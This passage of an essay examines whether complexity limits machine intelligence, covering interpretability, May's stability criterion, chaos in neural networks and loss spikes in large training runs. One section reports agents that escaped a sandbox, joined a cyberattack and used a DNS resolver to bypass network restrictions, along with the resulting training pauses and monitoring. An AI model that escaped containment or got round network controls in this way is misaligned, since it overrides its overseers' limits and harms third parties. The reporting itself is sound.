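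Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that Allen and Greaves had overestimated the brain's complexity. If every circuit in the brain had its own design, the plans would need hundreds of trillions of bytes, but the compressed genome is only about 50 million bytes, and perhaps half of that concerns the brain. The brain must therefore repeat a modest number of patterns many times and then vary them through learning. Kurzweil added that many existing software systems were more complex than this design.

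The comparison between genome and synapses is a good reason to doubt that engineers would have to design a mind circuit by circuit. But a short design may still be hard to find, and knowing that the plans would fit on a compact disc does not help anyone write them. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first nervous systems to human brains.

Others argued that builders need not understand what they build. In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Cannon (2011) argued that people could scan a brain in enough detail and run the result as a model without knowing how it works. Allen and Greaves had anticipated this in their fourth step, which requires knowledge of how the parts behave over time. Cannon answered that scans would eventually capture this behaviour too, and pointed to functional magnetic resonance imaging. That was a weak example, because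 the technique follows changes in blood flow over seconds, in blocks of tissue that each contain many thousands of neurons.

Fifteen years later, nobody has a detailed scientific account of human cognition or a working copy of a human brain. Allen and Greaves were right about both. But the third route, creating something from scratch, turned out to be possible. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, describes AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) as "surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain". Developers built these systems with a measure of error, a method of reducing it, and a great deal of data and computing power, but without a theory of reasoning or of language.

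The argument for the brake assumed that slow progress in understanding intelligence means slow progress in building it, and this has not held. A defender could still say that 2045 is some way off and that current models are not equivalent to a brain. Kurzweil's forecast has fared better than his expectation that the design principles would come largely from studying the brain. Cannon was right that builders could do without understanding, though scanning played no part. Legg came closest to what happened when he predicted that the work would become mainly experimental.

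Developers know how the training procedure works, how to run it on thousands of chips and which kinds of data tend to help. But they cannot explain how the finished network does what it does.

### What researchers can see inside a network

Interpretability research tries to supply that explanation. Its researchers have an advantage over neuroscientists because they can read every parameter exactly, record every signal, and change any part of the network and run it again. They have difficulty working out what billions of numbers do together.

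Researchers have sometimes fully worked out how a small network operates. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues reported doing this for a tiny network trained to add numbers as on a clock face, where the count returns to zero after reaching a fixed total. Without being told how, the network had learned to represent each number as an angle and to add numbers by combining rotations. The researchers could state this method as a formula and check it against the network's parameters.

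Researchers can only partly explain how large language models work. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic identified patterns of activity in a model that represented particular ideas, and changed the model's behaviour by strengthening them. When they strengthened the pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge in almost every answer. In 2025 they traced how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. One set of pathways estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the model then combined the two. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, which was not the method it had used.

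The same researchers judged that their tracing gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They had to replace parts of the model with a more readable substitute that only approximated them, and a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours of work. The model they studied was much weaker than the leading ones of late 2026, which nobody has explained as fully as Nanda and colleagues explained a network that does clock arithmetic. Partial explanations can still help, mostly by revealing problems, such as a model planning to mislead its users. But researchers who find no such plan can't conclude that there isn't one, because it may be in the part of the model they cannot read.

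Developers also monitor a model more simply, by reading the reasoning it writes out as it works, but this method may not last. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in September 2026 that laboratories may need to slow down as automated research advances and monitoring becomes less reliable (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*).

### Building and controlling

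Developers can train a network if they can measure its errors and reduce them. To control the trained network, they need to anticipate what it will do in situations unlike its training, notice when it does something else, and be able to stop it. None of this requires a complete theory, just as someone can keep a pinball on course without forecasting its path. According to Amodei, control depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back "when something looks wrong".

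In 2026 two companies did hold models back. In July, OpenAI was testing models inside a sandbox, a computing environment normally cut off from the internet. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that thousands of agents escaped and that hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents had singled out Hugging Face as a possible source of material for completing the test, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). They were highly capable and were pursuing the task OpenAI had set them, but OpenAI failed to contain them.

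OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July, and late that month it stopped some of its training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, names two developments behind the slowdown. One was the Hugging Face incident. The other was early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own safety rules. "Our standards for monitoring, alignment, and security must stay ahead of those risks," OpenAI wrote, adding that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" to meet them. (Alignment means getting a model to act as its developers intend.)

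The pause covered reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries things and receives rewards for success. According to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a Chinese news report (Liu, 2026), some of this work had restarted by mid-August, but the largest run OpenAI had planned was still on hold. Meanwhile, OpenAI was using smaller runs to study how models behaved and to test its safeguards. Its new monitoring system was designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of spotting suspicious activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. The extra computing is used to keep control of a model that already works.

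The safeguards soon failed. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to have no internet access was taking a test of its ability to search for information. It discovered that it could reach a DNS resolver, the service that translates web addresses into numerical ones, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI said the incident "exposed a gap in our controls over network restrictions". Kahn reports that the company again stopped training its most advanced models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had done more red-teaming, which means attacking its own system to look for weaknesses.

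OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place, and that it expected to "hit pause" again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, lists sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while the company uses the model internally, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release.

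Anthropic's delay had no incident behind it. The company put off pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces Amodei's explanation. Anthropic had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". The delay was mainly meant to let the company protect the new model's weights better and align the model more reliably. (Weights are parameters, and anyone who stole them could run the model.)

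Lotz (2026) adds in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research on making later models more capable. Amodei still considers halting AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

Both companies described systems they could build but could not yet contain, monitor, align or secure to their own satisfaction. Neither reported that a larger network had failed to train, or that its engineers could not get a more complex system to work. On their account, the pauses are evidence about the difficulty of controlling these systems and do not support a hard limit on how intelligent a machine engineers can build.

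Some readers doubted that account. Liu quotes a suggestion that AI companies might start citing safety to explain training runs that had gone badly, and notes that outsiders can hardly tell the difference. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and was moving its computers to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. If a pause concealed a run that was too complex to work, that would be evidence for a ceiling on machine intelligence. OpenAI's reasons have some outside support. The head of Hugging Face spoke publicly about the attack, and in August OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still expected to release a new model soon, with the pause affecting only later ones. Anthropic's explanation is harder to check, since no outside event prompted the delay.

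## When large interconnected systems become unstable

In the early 1970s, a set of computer trials and a two-page mathematical paper suggested that large systems whose parts affect one another at random can be unstable even when each part is stable on its own. This work provides the most precise version of the second premise, that complex systems break down past some threshold, because it includes a formula for the threshold.

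The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby concluded, partly from experiments with a device called the homeostat, that richer connections make a system less stable. He and Mark Gardner tested the idea two decades later, when computers were fast enough (Luboeinski, Claro and colleagues, 2023, *Stabilization through self-coupling in networks of small-world and scale-free topology*). Their 1970 trials used systems of 4, 7 and 10 variables. They gave every variable some tendency to return to its resting value, then linked a set fraction of the variables, with links and strengths chosen at random. The computer then calculated whether the whole system would return to rest after a small disturbance.

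Repeating this many times gave the probability of stability for each fraction of links. Systems with few links tended to be stable, but the probability fell suddenly past a critical fraction, and more steeply in larger systems. A year later, Weintraub and Makridakis (1971) found in *On the synthesis of general systems* that for linear systems the probability of stability falls exponentially with the number of variables.

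### May's criterion

Trials with ten variables cannot show what happens with thousands. In 1972 Robert May, a physicist moving into ecology, worked out when large systems become unstable.

May started with n parts, each of which returns to rest by itself at a rate of 1, called its damping. Each part affects each other part with probability C, so C is the fraction of possible links that are present. The effects are as likely to be positive as negative, and their typical strength is their standard deviation, σ (sigma). If σ is 0.2, a disturbance of one unit in one part typically pushes a linked part up or down at a rate of 0.2.

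The system's stability depends on its eigenvalues, the rates at which different patterns of disturbance grow or shrink. Suppose two parts would each return to rest at a rate of 1 on their own, but each also pushes the other in the direction it has moved itself, with a strength of 0.5. If both start the same small distance above rest, the pushes slow their return to a rate of 0.5. If one starts above rest and the other equally far below, the pushes speed up their return to a rate of 1.5. The eigenvalues are −0.5 and −1.5, and every other disturbance is a mixture of these two patterns.

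With a strength of 1.5, the eigenvalues become +0.5 and −2.5. A positive eigenvalue means growth, so if both parts start even slightly above rest they move further and further away from it, although each part alone is stable. A system of n parts has n eigenvalues, and a single positive one makes it unstable. (Some eigenvalues are complex numbers, which describe disturbances that oscillate. In that case the real part gives the rate of growth.)

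Allesina and Tang (2015), in *The stability–complexity relationship at age 40*, derive May's result in a few steps:

1. With no links, all n eigenvalues equal −1.
2. Links scatter the eigenvalues. Each part receives pushes from about nC others, and because their signs are random they partly cancel. Their combined strength is therefore about σ√(nC) instead of σnC, just as 100 random steps forwards or backwards usually leave a walker only about 10 steps from the start.
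3. A theorem called the circular law makes this exact for very large systems. Plotted with growth rate on the horizontal axis and oscillation on the vertical, the eigenvalues fill a disc centred on −1 with a radius of σ√(nC).
4. The rightmost point of the disc is −1 + σ√(nC). The system is almost certainly stable if this is negative, which means σ√(nC) < 1, and almost certainly unstable if it is positive.

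May reasoned from the physicist Eugene Wigner's mathematics of heavy atomic nuclei. Mathematicians didn't prove the circular law in its most general form until 2010, but May found that the formula agreed with Gardner and Ashby's trials to within 30%, even for four variables.

If σ is 0.2 and C is 0.1, the criterion becomes 0.2 × √(0.1n) < 1, so the system becomes unstable beyond 250 parts. To raise that threshold to 1,000 parts, engineers would have to halve σ to 0.1, cut C to 0.025 or double the damping of every part.

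But n appears in the formula only as part of nC, which is the average number of parts that affect any one part. When σ is 0.2, the threshold is 25 links per part, whether the system has 250 parts or a million. What May's criterion limits is coupling. Size matters only if each new part also adds links to the existing ones, as it does when C stays fixed. (Allesina and Tang note that the circular law assumes that the number of links per part keeps growing with the system. In 2015 they listed the case with a cap on links as an open problem, so the figure of 25 is only approximate there.)

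### The ecologists' dispute

May applied the result to ecosystems, where the parts are species and the links are relations such as eating and competing. Until then, according to Dunne's *Diversity/Complexity/Stability*, the conventional wisdom in ecology was that "complexity begets stability". In 1955 Robert MacArthur had argued that a food web with many species gives energy many routes from resources to consumers, so if one route fails another can replace it. Charles Elton had pointed out that populations fluctuate conspicuously in mathematical models with one predator and one prey, according to *The feasibility of equilibria in large ecosystems*. He assumed that they would fluctuate less in models with more species, but nobody had tested this.

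Jacquet (2016) traces the debate to the apparent conflict between the theory and the complex ecosystems that exist in nature, such as tropical forests, coral reefs and intertidal communities. Part of the conflict is over the meaning of "stability", since MacArthur was describing what happens when a route fails completely and May was describing small disturbances to a system that stays intact. *Stability of large systems* distinguishes two other kinds of stability and finds both men right in some sense. If interaction strengths scale with size in a reasonable way, more complex systems are better at keeping small disturbances small, but worse at keeping the same overall behaviour when the interactions themselves change slightly.

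May thought complex ecosystems could be consistent with the theorem, and looked for ways nature might satisfy it. A species should interact more weakly the more others it interacts with. He also considered dividing the species into blocks. Using Gardner and Ashby's figures, he estimated that 12 species with 15% of their possible links are almost never stable, but are stable 35% of the time if the same number of links is arranged within three separate blocks of four.

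Under May's criterion, dividing a system into modules in this way makes no difference to its stability, though this result is often taken as an argument for modules. The average number of links per species is the same in both cases (12 × 0.15 and 4 × 0.45 both equal 1.8), so σ√(nC) does not change. The modular system is stable more often because its blocks are small. With only four parts, the threshold is not sharp, so a block past it can still be stable by chance. All three blocks must be stable at once, which happens 35% of the time if each has a chance of about 70%. With 30 blocks, the chance that all are stable would be about 1 in 36,000.

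Later theory gives even less reason to think that modules make a system stable. *Evolutionary constraints on the complexity of genetic regulatory networks* (2018) cites one study that found hierarchical and modular networks less stable than random ones, and another that found greater modularity tended to make instability more likely. Allesina and Tang's review treats the effect of modules as unsettled. Modules may still help engineers, as Simon's argument about building suggests they should, but probably not because grouping the links makes a random system stable.

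### How the links are arranged

In May's model, the effect of one part on another is independent of the effect in the other direction. In real systems, the two effects are usually related. For example, lions eating gazelles helps the lions and harms the gazelles.

This changes the result a great deal. Take two parts again, but let one push the other up while the other pushes it down. A disturbance now goes back and forth between them, and their damping shrinks it at a rate of 1 however strong the links are. A thermostat works in this way, because the heater warms the room and the warm room turns the heater down. (Real control systems can still fail if the correction arrives too late, which this model leaves out.)

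*Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* (Allesina and Tang, 2012) extended May's criterion to pairs of species whose effects on each other are correlated. The criterion becomes σ√(nC)(1 + ρ) < 1, where ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two effects in each pair. With C = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, systems with random links lose stability at 41 species. Predator-prey systems, where ρ is about −0.64, lose it at 303. Systems where both effects in each pair have the same sign, as in a mixture of competition and mutual benefit, lose it at 15.

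As ρ approaches −1, the limit disappears. Allesina and Tang conclude that predator–prey systems "can be arbitrarily large and complex" and still be stable, provided that each predator and its prey are tightly coupled. Stabilizing a random system requires weakening the interactions, removing some of them or increasing the damping. A predator–prey system, by contrast, can become more stable when its typical interactions get stronger, as long as the overall spread σ stays the same. Shuffling the same interaction strengths into new positions turns one kind of system into another, so the difference in stability comes from the arrangement alone.

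Arrangement can also make a system less stable. If all the effects are positive, they no longer cancel, and their total grows with nC instead of its square root. With σ = 0.2 and C = 0.1, the limit falls from 250 parts to about 63. Structure found in nature can lower the limit too. In Allesina and Tang's simulations, predator–prey systems with up to 314 species were stable at least half the time, but a realistic food web lowered that maximum to 149.

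May specified only the average and spread of the link strengths, not their distribution. In *The stability of large random matrices and their products*, Cohen and Newman (1984) constructed counterexamples to May's claims and to a later version by the mathematician H. M. Hastings. One difficulty with May's original argument is that the circular law locates nearly all the eigenvalues, but a single stray one is enough to make a system unstable. Allesina and Tang explain in their review that no eigenvalues stray in very large systems if the link strengths have a finite fourth moment, which rules out distributions where extremely strong links are too common. They consider this a safe assumption in biology.

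Engineers cannot always assume it. In the earlier example, two parts that reinforced each other with a strength of 1.5 were unstable on their own. One such pair can make a much larger system unstable even when the other links are weak, so the average strength of the links is not enough to show whether a system is stable.

Parts also differ in how fast they respond, but in May's model they all have the same damping. *Component response rate variation underlies the stability of highly complex finite systems* (2018) found that this variation matters most in highly complex systems, whose chance of stability would otherwise be negligible. The largest stable systems in its simulations would have been unstable if all their parts had responded at the same speed.

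### Beyond the threshold

May's criterion applies to very small disturbances of a system at equilibrium, with all its populations above zero. It does not show that such an equilibrium exists, or what happens after a large disturbance. Allesina and Tang note in their review that even a stable system can amplify a small disturbance for a while before it dies away. A machine could therefore satisfy the criterion and still break after a large disturbance, or while a small one is growing.

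Failing the stability criterion is not always disastrous. The system might begin to oscillate, move to another resting state or become chaotic. Allesina and Tang describe a hypothesis in which ecosystems hover around the threshold. New species arrive and make the system unstable, then a few species die out and it becomes stable again. Complexity would then have a limit, but an ecosystem that exceeded it would lose only a few species.

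In *A Nonlinear Analogue of May-Wigner Instability Transition*, Fyodorov and Khoruzhenko (2015) studied what happens beyond the threshold. In their model, every part still tends to return to rest, but the forces between parts vary randomly and smoothly with the state of the whole system, so the model also covers states far from rest. They counted the resting states, where all the forces balance.

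The number of resting states depends on m, the damping divided by the combined strength of the interactions. When m is above 1, the system has one resting state on average, and it is stable. When m falls below 1, the average number of resting states grows exponentially with the number of parts N, roughly as e^(NΣ), where Σ = (m² − 1)/2 − ln m. At m = 0.5, where the combined strength of the interactions is twice the damping, Σ is about 0.32. A system with 100 parts would have about 90 trillion resting states on average.

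Fyodorov and Khoruzhenko expect the vast majority of these equilibria to be unstable, but how many are stable was still an open question in 2015. They had an answer only for systems that always move downhill, like a ball rolling over a landscape. In those systems, a tiny fraction of the equilibria are stable, but there are still exponentially many of them.

This is better evidence for a loss of predictability than for a hard limit. The damping still keeps the system's state from growing without bound, but where it ends up, or whether it settles at all, may depend on exactly where it started. Fyodorov and Khoruzhenko add that a model of randomly connected neurons has a very similar explosion in the number of resting states near its threshold.

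### Systems that someone selects

Engineers choose a machine's links rather than drawing them at random. People write working programs even though a random string of letters is almost never one. Similarly, May's theorem shows that stable systems are rare among randomly connected ones past the threshold, but it does not show how hard they are to find.

If someone drew all 30 blocks of four species at random and tested only the whole system, finding a stable system would take about 36,000 attempts on average. If they tested each block separately and kept the stable ones, they would need to draw only about 43 blocks on average, with the same kind of random links. May's criterion does not reflect this advantage of modules because it covers only systems built without testing along the way. The advantage depends on keeping the blocks nearly independent, since strong links between them could make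 a system of stable blocks unstable.

Designers can also guarantee stability instead of relying on probability. *Stability of large dynamical systems using Gershgorin Disc Theorem* (Patil and Meena, 2026) uses a theorem that places every eigenvalue inside at least one of n discs, one for each part. In May's setting, each disc is centred on −1, and its radius is the total strength of the pushes the part receives, ignoring their signs. If that total is less than the damping for every part, the system is stable whatever its size and however its links are arranged. With links of strength 0.2, a system is guaranteed to be stable if no part receives more than four links. This limit is far lower than the 25 allowed in May's random systems because the guarantee has to cover the worst possible arrangement.

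Patil and Meena argue that size and the density of links are not enough to tell whether a real system is stable. They simulated networks of 2,000 parts in which a few hubs had far more links than the rest, and found that the most connected hub largely determined whether the network was stable. Someone building such a network would therefore know to check that hub first for signs of instability.

Keeping a larger network stable can also take little extra damping. Luboeinski and colleagues simulated networks of 100 to 1,500 parts in which the number of links per part stayed roughly constant. Their fitted curves imply that a tenfold increase in size requires about 20 to 30% more damping on average, depending on the type of network. When some parts could remain weakly damped, the average had to roughly triple. Ashby had warned that parts with too much damping hardly respond to one another, so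 the system becomes a collection of isolated pieces.

Ashby's warning suggests how complexity might still limit machine intelligence. If a more intelligent machine needed each part to respond strongly to a fixed share of all the others, each part would need more links as the machine grew. Engineers would then have to keep finding better arrangements or adding damping, and the damping might eventually stop the parts from working together. But May's theorem doesn't show that intelligence needs this kind of coupling.

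Evolution also selects, and gene networks may show the results. *Evolutionary constraints on the complexity of genetic regulatory networks* found that in bacteria, the fraction of possible links between genes falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of genes. Larger networks therefore have about the same number of links per gene as smaller ones, which May's criterion would predict if unstable networks had died out. Other pressures could produce the same pattern, for example if each extra link were a disadvantage in itself.

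A network's stability depends on both its wiring and its size. *Generation of Realistic Gene Regulatory Networks by Enriching for Feed-Forward Loops* compared five ways of generating artificial gene networks. Randomly wired networks were far less stable than the others, but all five kinds became more fragile as they grew if the density and strength of their links stayed the same.

Training a neural network is another form of selection. If a change in the parameters makes the network's output run out of control, its errors increase, and training tends to undo the change. But this protects the network only against problems that show up in training. Links added later to other programs or networks have not been through this selection.

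In some human-made systems, nobody selects the links. Hogg, Huberman and Youssefmir (1995), in *The Instability of Markets*, applied similar reasoning to financial markets, which deregulation and faster trading were linking. They found that instability becomes more likely as the couplings between markets grow, even if every market is stable by itself.

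## Whether neural networks become unstable as they grow

Engineers usually set a neural network's parameters at random before training, so it starts out as the kind of randomly connected system to which May's criterion applies. Forrester and Nagao name neural networks as another case for the same analysis in *Eigenvalue statistics of the real Ginibre ensemble* (2007). In 1988 the physicists Haim Sompolinsky, Andrea Crisanti and Hans-Jürgen Sommers worked out when a large random network becomes chaotic.

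### What makes a random network chaotic

Their model has N neurons, and each one receives signals from all the others. The state of neuron i, written xᵢ, changes at the rate

dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ tanh(xⱼ)

The first term pulls the neuron back towards zero. The second adds up the signals from the other neurons, where Jᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i. On average, half the connections are positive and half are negative. The function tanh keeps every signal between −1 and 1, so activity in the network cannot grow without limit.

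The typical strength of a connection is g/√N, where g is called the gain. *Harnessing and modulating chaos to sample from neural generative models* (2024) explains that dividing by √N keeps the spread of each neuron's total input constant as the network grows. In a very large network, all activity dies away if g is below 1. Above 1, the activity becomes chaotic, and its Lyapunov exponent increases with g.

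May's formula gives the same threshold. With σ = g/√N and every possible link present, σ√(nC) equals g, and the size of the network cancels out. Growth therefore causes chaos in this model only if engineers don't weaken the connections to match. A network with a gain of 0.9 is stable whether it has 100 neurons and connections of typical strength 0.09, or a million neurons and connections of typical strength 0.0009. But if engineers kept the strength at 0.09 while they added neurons, the gain would pass 1 at about 124 neurons and reach 90 at a million.

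Weakening the connections between neurons gives each neuron less effect on any other, but the combined input a neuron receives from the rest of the network is as strong as before. The neurons therefore avoid the isolation that Ashby worried about in heavily damped systems.

The threshold for chaos also depends on how the neurons respond to input. Kadmon and Sompolinsky (2015), in *Transition to chaos in random neuronal networks*, found that when a neuron's output rises very sharply near its firing threshold, a large network has no quiet state and fluctuates chaotically even at a small gain. A designer who wants an orderly network therefore has to choose a suitable response as well as connection strengths.

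According to *Freezing chaos without synaptic plasticity* (2025), the many resting states that appear beyond the threshold are unstable, so activity never settles in any of them. *Exploring high-dimensional random landscapes* (2025) describes an argument that, near the transition, the growth in the number of resting states follows the Lyapunov exponent.

### Signals passing through layers

In the 1988 model, signals circulate among the neurons indefinitely. In a language model, they pass once through a stack of layers, typically between a few dozen and a hundred, so depth corresponds to time. An engineer can feed two slightly different inputs into an untrained network and compare the signals after each layer. The difference grows from layer to layer in what theorists call the chaotic phase, and shrinks in the ordered phase until the network gives the same output for every input.

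*Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks* (2023) likens this to transitions in physics that involve a state a system cannot leave. An epidemic, for example, cannot restart once nobody is infected. Similarly, once two signals are identical, no later layer can separate them.

The same thing happens in reverse during training, when gradients, the numbers that determine how far to change each parameter, pass backwards through the layers. *Deep Learning Theory Review* (2019) recounts that gradients vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic phase. In either case, the early layers learn nothing useful.

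In very wide networks, whether a small difference shrinks or grows from layer to layer depends on the spread of the initial parameters, not on the number of units in a layer. Depth matters because these changes compound. After 100 layers, a difference that shrinks by 10% per layer is down to about 0.003% of its original size, while one that grows by 10% per layer is almost 14,000 times as large. If the change is only 1% per layer, the difference shrinks to 37% of its original size or grows to 2.7 times that size.

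*Deep Information Propagation* (2016) turned this into a test of which networks can be trained. It defines a depth scale, the number of layers over which a difference falls to about 37% of its starting value. A difference that shrinks by 10% per layer has a depth scale of 9.5 layers, and one that shrinks by 1% has a depth scale of about 100. In the paper's experiments, networks were trainable when they were not much deeper than this scale. The scale is infinite at the boundary between order and chaos, so a network of any depth should be trainable if its initial parameters are close enough to that boundary. Deeper networks need parameters closer to the boundary, but engineers can calculate suitable values.

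This boundary is called the "edge of chaos", a phrase also used for the idea that networks work best there. *Statistical field theory for neural networks* (2019) cites several studies in which random networks processed information best close to the onset of chaos, and Susnjak and colleagues cite a popular hypothesis that brains operate near such a point. Even a fully chaotic network can be useful. *Harnessing and modulating chaos* uses one to generate variation, which a second network turns into random samples.

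The edge of chaos is a particular setting of a network's connection strengths. A network of any size can be on either side of it, so a growing network won't necessarily reach it.

The theory also describes networks before training, and training changes them. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Farid (2026) measured how each layer of Pythia, a family of small open language models, stretches tiny differences between inputs. Training made individual layers stretch these differences more. But it also made the directions of greatest stretching line up less closely from one layer to the next, which should limit how far the stretching compounds.

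### Training near the limit of stability

Training can also become unstable, because it repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to reduce the loss, a measure of error. In the simplest method, gradient descent, each step moves the parameters downhill by the slope of the loss times a constant called the learning rate. In a valley with curvature λ, a step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ. If the curvature is 10, a learning rate of 0.1 reaches the bottom in one step. At 0.19, each step overshoots to the other side but ends 10% closer to the bottom than it began. Steps move away from the bottom when ηλ is greater than 2, so at 0.21 each one ends 10% further away.

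In practice, networks train right at this limit. Farid describes a 2021 result by Cohen and colleagues, who found that the curvature rises during training until it reaches 2/η and then hovers there, while the loss continues to fall, though unevenly. In a small language model that Farid trained, the curvature in several directions was 5 to 14% above the limit. Training still worked, so here too a real system crossed the instability threshold of a simplified model without failing.

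Much larger learning rates make training fail, and it is hard to predict exactly at what rate failure begins. Farid mapped which learning rates worked for a tiny network with a separate rate for each of its two layers. The border between success and failure was jagged, even when magnified 25 times. Close to that border, one successful run is weak evidence that a nearly identical run will succeed. Engineers can avoid the problem by choosing lower rates, though training then takes longer.

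### An early failure at scale

In large training runs, the usual sign of instability is a loss spike, a sudden jump in the loss. Many spikes disappear within a few steps. In the worst cases, the loss never comes back down, which engineers call divergence.

The best-documented early case is GLM-130B, a 130-billion-parameter model that Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI trained in 2022. In *GLM-130B*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022) report more than 30 failed preliminary trials at about that scale. Their experience with models of around 10 billion parameters had not led them to expect such difficulties. Spikes in the loss became more frequent as training went on, and some ended with a loss that the computer could no longer represent as a number. OPT-175B and BLOOM-176B, two other models of the period, had similar trouble.

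The team spent months tracing the causes. With one common design, the values in the deeper layers became extremely large. Attention scores, which a language model uses to relate words to one another, exceeded 65,504, the largest value the 16-bit number format can hold. A third cause was the embedding layer, which converts words into numbers. Early in training, its gradients were often several orders of magnitude larger than those of other layers, and they usually surged a few steps before training collapsed.

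This is evidence for the second premise, because the first two problems appeared as the network grew. But each problem had a specific cause, and the team found a remedy. The final run took about two months on 96 servers and covered 400 billion tokens (words or parts of words). It diverged three times late in training, and each time the team got training to resume by shrinking the embedding layer's gradients further.

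### How engineers keep training stable

Normalisation rescales the numbers that pass between layers. One widely used version divides each list of numbers by its root mean square, a kind of average size. The list (3, 4) has a root mean square of about 3.54, so it becomes (0.85, 1.13). The list (300, 400) becomes the same. The next layer therefore receives numbers of a standard size, however large the signals from earlier layers are.

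Scaled initialisation gives larger networks smaller starting parameters, like the division by √N in the 1988 model. GLM-130B used DeepNorm, which combines scaled initialisation with normalisation. In a network with L layers, DeepNorm multiplies the signal entering each layer by √(2L) before adding the layer's contribution, and it divides some of the layer's initial parameters by the same number. This number is about 11.8 for GLM-130B, which has 70 layers. Each layer therefore changes the signal only slightly, and changes it less in deeper networks. Zeng and colleagues also cut the embedding layer's gradients to a tenth of their size, which prevented most of the remaining spikes.

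A more recent remedy is to limit attention scores. Attention gives every pair of tokens a score, and an exponential function turns the scores into shares of influence. If one score is 100 higher than the rest, that token gets practically all the influence. *Kimi K2* (2025), the report on Moonshot's trillion-parameter model, describes a test on a smaller network of 53 billion parameters. Moonshot trained it with Muon, which helps a network learn more from each token than the usual training method does, but attention scores quickly passed 1,000, a level that usually leads to instability.

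Moonshot's solution, QK-Clip, checks the largest score in each attention head (one of the units in a layer that compute attention) after every training step. If the score exceeds 100, QK-Clip reduces the parameters that produced it. Two sets of parameters multiply together to give a score, so if a head's largest score is 400, QK-Clip halves both sets and the score falls to 100. Only a small minority of heads need this. In the full-size run, the highest scores rose to the cap of 100 and stayed there at first, but after about 30% of the training steps they had fallen to a normal range by themselves. The run covered 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike.

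### Large runs in 2025 and 2026

Other recent runs have been less stable. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports "notable instability challenges" in training two models, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion parameters. Both are mixtures of experts, as are Kimi K2 and most other very large open models. In this design, many layers contain hundreds of separate blocks called experts, and a small network called a router sends each token to only a few of them.

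Returning to an earlier saved copy of the model stopped DeepSeek's spikes only temporarily. Its engineers noticed that spikes always accompanied extreme values in the expert layers, and that the router seemed to make those values worse. They broke this cycle by letting the router choose experts using slightly older parameters than the rest of the network, which loosens the coupling between the two. This slows training by about 20% while it is on, but the system turns it on only after a spike, so it adds a negligible amount to total training time. The engineers also clamped some of the values inside the experts to between −10 and 10. They say it is still an open question why these two methods work.

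The most detailed record is *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (its models are unrelated to Kimi K2). The university trained six models. While training the largest, which has 375 billion parameters, it had to go back past the most recent saved copy 40 times. At one point the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. When the team restarted from a copy saved about 50 steps earlier, the loss usually spiked again at almost the same step. Going back about 3,500 steps got the run past that point, but new spikes appeared a little later. The system restarted from one saved copy more than 40 times before the engineers got past the problem by going back further. The run eventually finished training on all 15.1 trillion tokens.

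The six models share most of their design, so comparing them is a rough test of whether size causes instability. The largest was the least stable, with 13.8 rollbacks per 100,000 steps in the first phase of training and 4.6 in the second. But the model with 7 billion parameters had 3.9 rollbacks per 100,000 steps, while the other four, including two with more than 30 billion parameters, had at most 1.2. The 7-billion and 32-billion models were trained on the same text in the same order, yet the smaller one had 43 rollbacks and the larger one had 13. Size may well have contributed to the largest model's instability, but it does not explain why the 7-billion model was less stable than the 32-billion one.

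K2-Horizon's engineers could hardly predict the spikes. Unusually large gradients signaled a higher chance of a spike only within the next ten steps, and they may have been part of the spike itself. The engineers relied on frequent checks and corrections, just as a device could keep a pinball on course without predicting its path far ahead. Every 30 minutes, a program checked the recent losses and restarted the run from a saved copy if they had stayed too high.

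Some spikes are unrelated to the network's size. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two of them to faulty training text, such as long passages that repeated a single token. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) attributes spikes in a model with 300 billion parameters to particular combinations of data and the state of the training method. The longer spikes could lower test results almost to the level of guessing. The developers found it hard to eliminate spikes completely, so their system skips the affected update and mixes the same text back in later.

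Other teams had almost no spikes. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports one in an entire run. Its developers used measurements that caught three kinds of problem early: rounding errors in Muon, experts that stopped contributing, and runaway values in a few experts. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes three models of 6, 26 and 400 billion parameters, all trained without a spike. The models normalise signals before and after each layer's main calculation.

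| Report | Parameters | Parameters used for each token | Training tokens | Instability in the main run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | 130 billion | 130 billion | 0.4 trillion | Three late divergences |
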